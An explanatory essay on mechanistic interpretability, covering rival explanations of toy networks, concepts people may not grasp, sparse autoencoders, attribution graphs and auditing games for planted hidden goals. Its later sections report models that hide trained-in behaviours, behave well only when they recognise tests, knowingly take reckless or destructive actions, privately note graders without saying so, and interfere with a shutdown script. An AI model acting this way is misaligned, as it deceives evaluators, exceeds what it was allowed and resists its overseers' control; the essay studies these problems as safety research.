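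A more worrying case is a plausible explanation that passes one test until a second kind of test casts doubt on it. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one to get 91. If Llama 3.1 8B stores the carry somewhere, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Researchers found a two-dimensional part of the activations where this replacement worked. But when they removed that part, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently doesn't need it to add. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

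### A dispute about shuffles

Two groups of researchers disagreed about how very similar small networks worked, and later work largely explained the disagreement. The networks learned to combine two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, which gives 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle a by a square table of numbers, ρ(a), so that multiplying the tables for two shuffles gives the table for their combination. The network would then score each possible answer c by

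tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the table's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. For addition modulo 113, the tables are rotations and the formula becomes 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score.

The evidence looked strong. In the main network, two such formulas explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and using only those two reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers also found the expected tables in the weights and activations, and showed that removing these tables destroyed the network's performance.

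Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. On their account, the network sorts shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5. The combined shuffle is in this set if the place where the first shuffle puts the card from place 1 is the same place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 5. A neuron checks this by assigning a number to each place for one shuffle and the opposite number for the other, so the total is zero exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and ending places, are enough to identify any shuffle.

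The scores couldn't show which explanation was right. In the simplest kind of table, the trace is the number of cards that a shuffle leaves in place, so the matrix formula gives a higher score to an answer that puts more cards where the correct answer puts them. A network that counts shared cosets scores answers in much the same way. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their account too, and said they couldn't reproduce the rest. They also found effects that only cosets seemed to explain. For instance, the networks did better when the researchers replaced the function that turns negative sums into zero with one that makes them positive.

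*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* showed that the neurons' weights have both the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues described and the one that Stander and colleagues described. It also explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer, which neither group had worked out. The paper tests this explanation with compact proofs, which measure an explanation by the accuracy it can guarantee. Across 100 networks, proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. Proofs based on cosets alone never guaranteed any accuracy.

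The new account gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks. For many of these, the researchers found specific ways the weights departed from the account. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The researchers also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so passing those tests was only weak evidence for the account.

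In this case, two explanations that seemed incompatible turned out to be incomplete, and holding them to a stricter standard led to a better one. That is encouraging, but the networks had a single hidden layer and performed a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Networks that do a task equally well can do it in different ways, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that learned to track whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones, which is repeated XOR. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

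*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two networks share an explanation without first finding it. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm intact, and then compares activations. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably use the same algorithm, and the method gives a score close to 1. If it is always more similar to its own variants, the score is 0.

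They tried this on six hand-built algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

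If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that uses the same algorithm. They would still need to know which parts of each model don't matter. The comparison also assumes that similar algorithms produce activations related by a linear translation.

### When the rivals predict different things

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control a network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, the XOR formulas agree on all four possible inputs, so someone who only wants to predict the output can use either.

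The choice matters more to someone who wants to change the network. If the network computes "A or B" and "A and B" separately, disabling the "A and B" step turns XOR into an ordinary "or". If it uses the other formula, it has no such step to disable. Further training might also affect the two mechanisms differently.

Explanations that agree on every tested input are less useful for prediction if they disagree out of distribution. Suppose a network identifies leap years, but researchers have tested it only on the years 1901 to 2099. One possible explanation is that it checks whether the year is divisible by four. Another is that it also has a rule for century years. Both fit every result, including the results of patching between those years, but they make opposite predictions about 2100.

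Running the network on 2100 would eliminate one of them. Researchers can settle the disagreement this way whenever they can construct an input for which two explanations predict different outputs. If the explanations predict the same output for every possible input, the choice between them can't affect predictions about the unmodified network's outputs. The existence of several explanations that fit the same network therefore isn't by itself a fundamental limit on prediction.

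In practice, it is hard to know which input to try. Researchers who have found one good explanation usually don't have a list of the alternatives, and searching for every circuit that works can take far too long. Suppose a language model refuses every dangerous request in a test set. It might be responding to the danger, or to a style of wording that all the test requests share. Researchers who don't think of the second possibility won't check it by writing a dangerous request in a different style.

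A proof that covers all inputs avoids this difficulty, because its guarantee holds whichever explanation researchers used to find it. For models too large for such proofs, researchers can look for rival explanations and test the model on inputs where the explanations predict different results.

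## Whether people can grasp the concepts a network uses

Nanda and colleagues recognised the trigonometry in their network because they already knew trigonometry. Someone who had never learned about sines and cosines would have seen only wavy patterns in the weights, and would have had to learn trigonometry to understand the explanation. Another network might use a concept that nobody has learned yet, or that nobody could learn.

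### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a network uses with the concepts people understand. People may lack some of the network's concepts but be able to learn them with effort or a good explanation. "Alien concepts" matter to the network's computation, but nobody can effectively translate them into human terms. If a network relied heavily on alien concepts, researchers could find every circuit in it and still not understand what it was doing.

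Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people can grasp the concepts a network uses the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the system falls within some class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. People may need a lot of time, concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought to reach this understanding.

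Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that either form is true. The field depends on this conjecture, and they ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They think a convincing argument against even the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider working on mechanistic interpretability.

They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds can similarly understand any other mind of the same class. But simulating a network isn't the same as understanding it, so the comparison gives little reason to believe the principle. Nobody has defined the class of complexity either, and if it contained only systems that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. Even if the weak form is true, the part that people can't understand might be the dangerous part.

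Whether people can understand an explanation also depends on who they are and what they want it for. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and purpose. The matrix account of the card-shuffling networks is natural to a mathematician who studies symmetry but obscure to almost everyone else. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

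Researchers' tools depend on human assumptions too. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network trained to split the first network's activations into features. Its design is based on the assumptions that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at once. If a network stores a concept in some other way, the tool may output features that seem incoherent, and researchers could easily mistake a familiar concept for an alien one.

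### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned chess by playing against itself, so there was no obvious reason for it to develop human ideas about the game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that it developed many of them anyway, and that they could be read from its activations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, which yields a best line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the activations, using as few neurons as possible, such that

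v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the best line, and z⁻ for its activations along a worse one. Such a direction might represent something that the best plan achieves, such as more active pieces. To find advanced ideas, they used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

They then discarded more than 98% of the candidates. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new ones. This stage, which required that the earlier version not already know the concept, removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than grandmasters' games do, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

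Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
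|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined result rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance slightly weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a trade players normally avoid. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four after seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

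This is decent evidence that people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts, but the study was very small. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. They had tested for something similar with the AI students, which learned less from randomly chosen positions than from positions illustrating a concept, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters.

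We also can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable. The rejected candidates weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, since many may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle, but admitted that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. A chess player can use a concept that nobody can state, but someone checking a network for safety would have more trouble, because they have to state a claim about the network before they can test it.

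### New words for machine concepts

Researchers can coin a word for a concept that has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar words can mislead researchers. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests the network's concept is the same as ours. A new word would remind researchers that the two probably differ in ways they haven't yet discovered.

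Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that existing words can describe any concept. They accept that this may be possible, but point out how awkward life would be if we had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as AI systems surpass people, because we don't yet know how to do what those systems will do.

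Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, and the researchers train only the new word's list, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model score its own answers out of five, and trained a word on the difference between its high-scoring and low-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored them 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" this word. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest.

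So a word can help people discover what a model's concept covers, but they have to learn the word's meaning by seeing what it does. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried the shortcut of asking the model, Gemma, what the word means. They trained words for seven simple kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They gave Gemma a questionnaire about each word, and a second model condensed its answers into a description. To test the description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether Gemma's behaviour changed in the same way.

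On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change, the descriptions 83%, and the best single-word synonym for each concept 39%. But some of the synonyms that worked made no sense to people. Gemma's synonyms for a word that meant "one sentence long" included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from another Google model from 37 sentences to 4.

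An explanation can therefore pass a test of its effect on a machine even if a person learns nothing from it. It can also pass for the wrong reason. The description of the word for wrong answers produced 127% of the intended change, but it was an instruction to reply with things like random strings of characters, which is only one way to be wrong. All seven concepts were also human ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can describe a concept that people don't have.

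### AI systems that write explanations

If people are too slow or too limited to interpret large networks, AI systems might do it for them. An AI system could produce an explanation, check it, or help a person grasp it, but success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others.

AI systems can already do much of the work of explaining neural networks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the parts of six circuits that human researchers had already explained. For each part, the agent proposed several hypotheses about its function, ran experiments such as patching, and revised its ideas. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. Another AI model then judged which human explanation each of the agent's explanations matched.

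By this measure, the agent was competitive with the human experts, though it rarely matched them perfectly. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well.

Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the measure, including that some of the human explanations were questionable. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 passages, that token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent could therefore lose marks for describing this head correctly.

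The agent may also have already memorized some of the answers. When the researchers asked the underlying model about the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences with the right name, it listed the attention heads and their functions from memory. To test how much this mattered, they mixed scrambled data into the agent's experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The agent must have used the evidence to some extent, but its resistance to smaller amounts of noise could reflect either memory or an ability to filter out the noise.

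A proposed alternative test needs neither human explanations nor an AI judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Groups of heads that human experts had identified did better on this test than random groups, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. However, the test can only show that heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe what they do incorrectly.

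An accuracy figure also means little without a standard for how much accuracy is needed. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents a system that proposes, tests and refines explanations of single features, with a default target of 80% accuracy on test examples. That may be enough to give a researcher a rough idea of a feature. But if an account of a circuit relied on ten such explanations with independent errors, all ten would be right only about 11% of the time.

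### Who explains the explainer?

A more basic worry about using AI systems this way is that if we need one to explain a network we can't understand, we probably can't understand the AI system either. We could ask another system to explain the first one, but then we would have to trust that system, and so on without end.

The usual way to stop this regress is to check the explanation in a way that doesn't rely on trusting the explainer. This can work because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works, even if they don't trust the person who suggested it. If an AI system proposes a circuit, researchers can remove the rest of the network and see whether the circuit still does the task. If it supplies a proof about the network's accuracy, a simple program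 can check each step.

This reply works well for precise claims, but some checks, such as testing a circuit on every possible input, can themselves be extremely hard. An unreliable or dishonest system might also suggest only tests that its explanation will pass, so someone else should choose the tests. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends judging an explanation by how well it predicts data that weren't available when someone proposed it. It also favours explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that no small change would improve the balance between fitting the data and staying simple. A vague explanation that anyone could adjust to fit any result would fail this test.

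Even a perfect check doesn't give a person understanding. Suppose an AI system produced a million-page proof that a network never reveals a certain password, and a simple program confirmed every step. We would have excellent reason to believe the conclusion, even though we couldn't follow the proof. That would hold even if the proof were full of concepts alien to us, because we know the password and can recognise it in an output.

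A limit on which concepts people can grasp would matter for the claim that a network never tries to deceive its users. Before a program could check this claim, somebody would have to specify which computations count as trying to deceive. If the network had no concept that matched ours exactly, an AI system could offer only an approximate translation, and people would have to understand the network's concepts well enough to judge whether the translation was adequate. People might also fail to ask about a danger because they had no concept of it. An AI system could try to teach them the concept, but the best evidence that this can work comes from four world champions learning about a game they had studied for most of their lives, so it may not apply to other people or subjects.

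## How much has been learned from large language models

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that more than a decade of attempts to understand large networks mechanistically has produced little. They give a reason to expect such attempts to fail and list past failures.

### A decade of disappointing results

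Neural networks are complex systems, in which weak connections between many parts produce behaviour that no part has by itself. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't track molecules to forecast the weather, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could summarise a model with terabytes of weights in a paragraph, because if that were possible, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. And a summary would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

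Feature visualisation, a technique from 2015, shows what kind of image activates a neuron, but many of these images were too strange to interpret. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, and the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those neurons did the task less well when its format changed slightly.

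The comparison with weather is weaker than it seems, because forecasters still use a mechanism, but at a larger scale. They can ignore molecules because they have equations for pressure, temperature and wind, which physicists can derive from the way molecules behave. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Mechanistic researchers also treat features as directions across many neurons, so the two sides disagree less about scale than about whether to pick a few important concepts in advance or to look for everything the network uses and how it fits together. The contrast between terabytes and a paragraph doesn't apply to answers to single questions, and neither do the theorems about length.

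Potts disputes the charge that interpretability has produced no innovations. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new method for looking inside image classifiers to design the best one of its time, and the discovery of a common type of attention head later helped others design better language models. These benefits are real but don't show that anyone can vouch for a model's safety. A stronger reply is that little effort went into interpretability for most of the decade. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

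The problem with saliency maps also affects newer methods. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got results suggesting that parts of its brain were responding to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to report how uncertain it is. The salmon result was a good reason to distrust many published brain scans, but not to conclude that brains can't be understood. Similarly, the results from random networks are a good reason to distrust many published explanations,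 but not to conclude that networks can't be understood.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most recent disappointment on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to separate features that share the same neurons. It takes the activations h at one layer of a model and computes a strength for each of m features, where m is usually much larger than the number of neurons:

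fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ).

It then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₘφₘ.

Training adjusts the lists eᵢ and φᵢ and the numbers bᵢ, keeping each φᵢ at a fixed length, to make

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

as small as possible over a large body of text. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Afterwards, researchers read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

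Suppose a layer has two neurons but the model uses three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is present, with a strength of 2, the activations are about (−1, 1.73). Their dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the second feature, with the correct strength.

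But if the first two features are both present with a strength of 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. This simple autoencoder picks out the right features but gives them half their true strength, so the rebuilt activations are wrong. The method works best when few features are active at once, and it always leaves some error on a real model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues say they made slow progress because they tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how small it needed to be. They learned more by testing the autoencoders' features on particular tasks. For instance, they had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better out of distribution than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. Hendrycks and Hiscott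 add that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The DeepMind team still recommends them for finding things nobody has thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks it is better to collect examples and study those directly.

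### How an attribution graph works

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present but not how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to trace those connections one prompt at a time.

They first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to predict what the neurons in each layer will output, and each of its features can contribute to the predictions for several layers. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

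The researchers then replace the model's neurons with these features. The resulting "replacement model" is easier to read but makes mistakes. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones.

To study one prompt, they correct these mistakes by adding whatever the features failed to reproduce. Each correction appears in the graph as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix every attention head's choice of where to look. The input to a feature t, before its threshold, is then a simple sum over everything earlier that feeds into it:

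input to t = Σ aₛwₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph, with similar terms for the prompt's tokens and the error nodes.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. By default, this leaves about a tenth as many nodes, which explain about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand and label the groups.

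In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". It also showed a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin.

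If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers used a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. They then gave the original model the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is the kind of prediction that should be possible if the standard reply is right, and the researchers had chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But its success confirms only the outline of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually change whole groups of features at once, try the change at several layers and use the layer where it has the largest effect. Their predictions are reasonably good for a few layers after a change and much worse in later layers.

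Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures have a clear cause. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified that option, because attention heads carry out that step and the method doesn't explain where they attend. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain this. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have also replicated and extended the original method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability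 tools.

The error nodes are a harder problem. The model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like it, and unusual inputs are the ones people most need explained. Bigger transcoders make smaller errors, but nobody knows how small the errors can get.

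Larger transcoders can also split features too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature active on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so enlarging the transcoder to reduce its error can make it harder to state a general rule.

### Reading the neurons themselves

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, questioned whether such replacements are necessary. Cammarata had helped popularise the hypothesis that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons, but now thinks most of the evidence for it was misread.

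Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes Cammarata's main example, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had considered it a typical case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but Cammarata noticed that it responds to pointed shapes in general. It also activates on cats' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

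In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates from a sample of 500 neurons that about 70% have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, the estimate is about 90%, with another 7% having two related meanings. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes these figures and considers the work important, but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

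Someone who looks hard enough for a unifying idea will usually find one. The claim about pointed shapes is more convincing than most because it also predicts what the neuron will ignore. Cammarata's other explanations need the same kind of test. Researchers can also mislabel a feature even when the concept is simple. Ameisen and colleagues labelled a feature as "the sum ends in 5" when it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

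Nanda also doubts that knowing a neuron's main meaning reveals everything it takes part in. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active alongside one for socks, so a list of what each neuron means doesn't explain what the neurons do together. Still, if Cammarata is right, the most common explanation for why networks are hard to read is mostly wrong, which is good news for anyone who feared a permanent obstacle. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomed the essay but described mechanistic interpretability as "very far from being solved".

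### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether looking inside a model reveals anything useful by running an "auditing game". One team trains a model to have a secret goal or habit, and a second team, which may consist of AI agents, tries to discover it.

Anthropic built an agent that could talk to a suspect model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that searching the data and using the interpretability tools were key to winning a game that human researchers had played before. In one set-up, the agent succeeded 13% of the time.

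A larger test was less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) hid 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in some copies with example conversations and in others with documents that described the model as having it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which produced 56 models.

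An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write 25,000 tokens before naming ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. Besides ordinary chat, the agent had one additional tool at a time:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes varied texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
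| A second AI model that gets the suspect to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A second AI model that writes the openings of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools uses the suspect model's internals. The other internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, also did worse than the best outside methods. On the models easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations, they made almost no difference.

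These rates measure the agent as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent. It might ignore the tool, mistake noise for a clue or draw the wrong conclusion. The test also suits methods that don't look inside the model, because many of the models display their habits, such as flattering people, in conversation.

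*Pando* (2026) trained language models to follow known decision trees and varied whether the models explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were false or missing, some internal methods helped, especially those that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output, but most did not. Looking inside is therefore most useful when a model can't or won't explain itself truthfully, which is also the case that matters most for detecting deception.

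The tools are still changing. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In three tests on models that withheld information, they did better than every other method that used the model's internals. In two of the tests, they also at least matched the best methods that did not use internals. In one test, their accuracy was 59%, compared with 52% for the next best internal method.

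Discovering an unknown behaviour in a model is harder than locating the features behind it once someone knows how to trigger it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes two models with planted goals, such as promoting an imaginary dessert. The researchers looked for features that other models lacked, and suppressing those features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of cases to none. But they found the features using conversations in which the models were already pursuing the planted goals.

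It is also unclear whether success with planted behaviours would carry over to ones that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it may not, because researchers plant behaviours through narrow extra training and the results can depend heavily on how they do it.

### Examining models before release

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour before releasing it and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, this was because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented the belief that it was being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

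Erik Jenner had imagined nearly this experiment in reply to Park and called it unrealistically optimistic. The experiment worked even though nobody knew the full mechanism behind any of the model's answers. The 8% figure is still only an estimate, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested and could have changed its behaviour in other ways.

The method was also very simple. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, without a sparse autoencoder or circuit analysis. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this worked better than more complex methods.

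In the report it published with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Such analyses help to distinguish a model that knowingly breaks a rule from one that does so unknowingly, even though both behave the same way.

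Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the report, says that in coding exercises with many chances to cheat the grader, Fable 5 privately recognised in about 24% of training episodes that a program was grading its work. The model almost never mentioned this, so only the internal tools revealed it. This recognition affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

Nobody can calculate a success rate for examinations like these, because Anthropic can't count the problems its tools missed. The organisers of an auditing game can, because they know what they hid.

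### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda called the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead". Nanda expects neither interpretability nor outside tests to provide highly reliable protection against AI systems far more capable than people. One reason is that current interpretability tools leave errors that could conceal deception, and not finding deception is weak evidence that there is none. Many people hope interpretability will expose deception because models can fake their answers more easily than their internal computations. Nanda once accepted this argument but now thinks it holds outside tests to a higher standard than interpretability.

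Nanda still wants researchers to use interpretability alongside other safeguards. Suppose a behavioural test misses 10% of deceptive models and an internal test misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 3% of deceptive models will pass both. But if the internal test also misses every model that the behavioural test misses, 10% will pass both. An internal test is therefore most valuable when it fails for different reasons than the behavioural test does.

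In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up its goal of reverse-engineering networks almost completely. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures its progress on a related task that it can test today, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, when Google's Gemini model interfered with a script that was supposed to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

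The team doesn't claim to have shown that full understanding is impossible, and thinks some researchers should keep pursuing it. Hendrycks replied that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. Another commenter objected that the most important discoveries rarely start with a plan for how they will be useful, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have given one.

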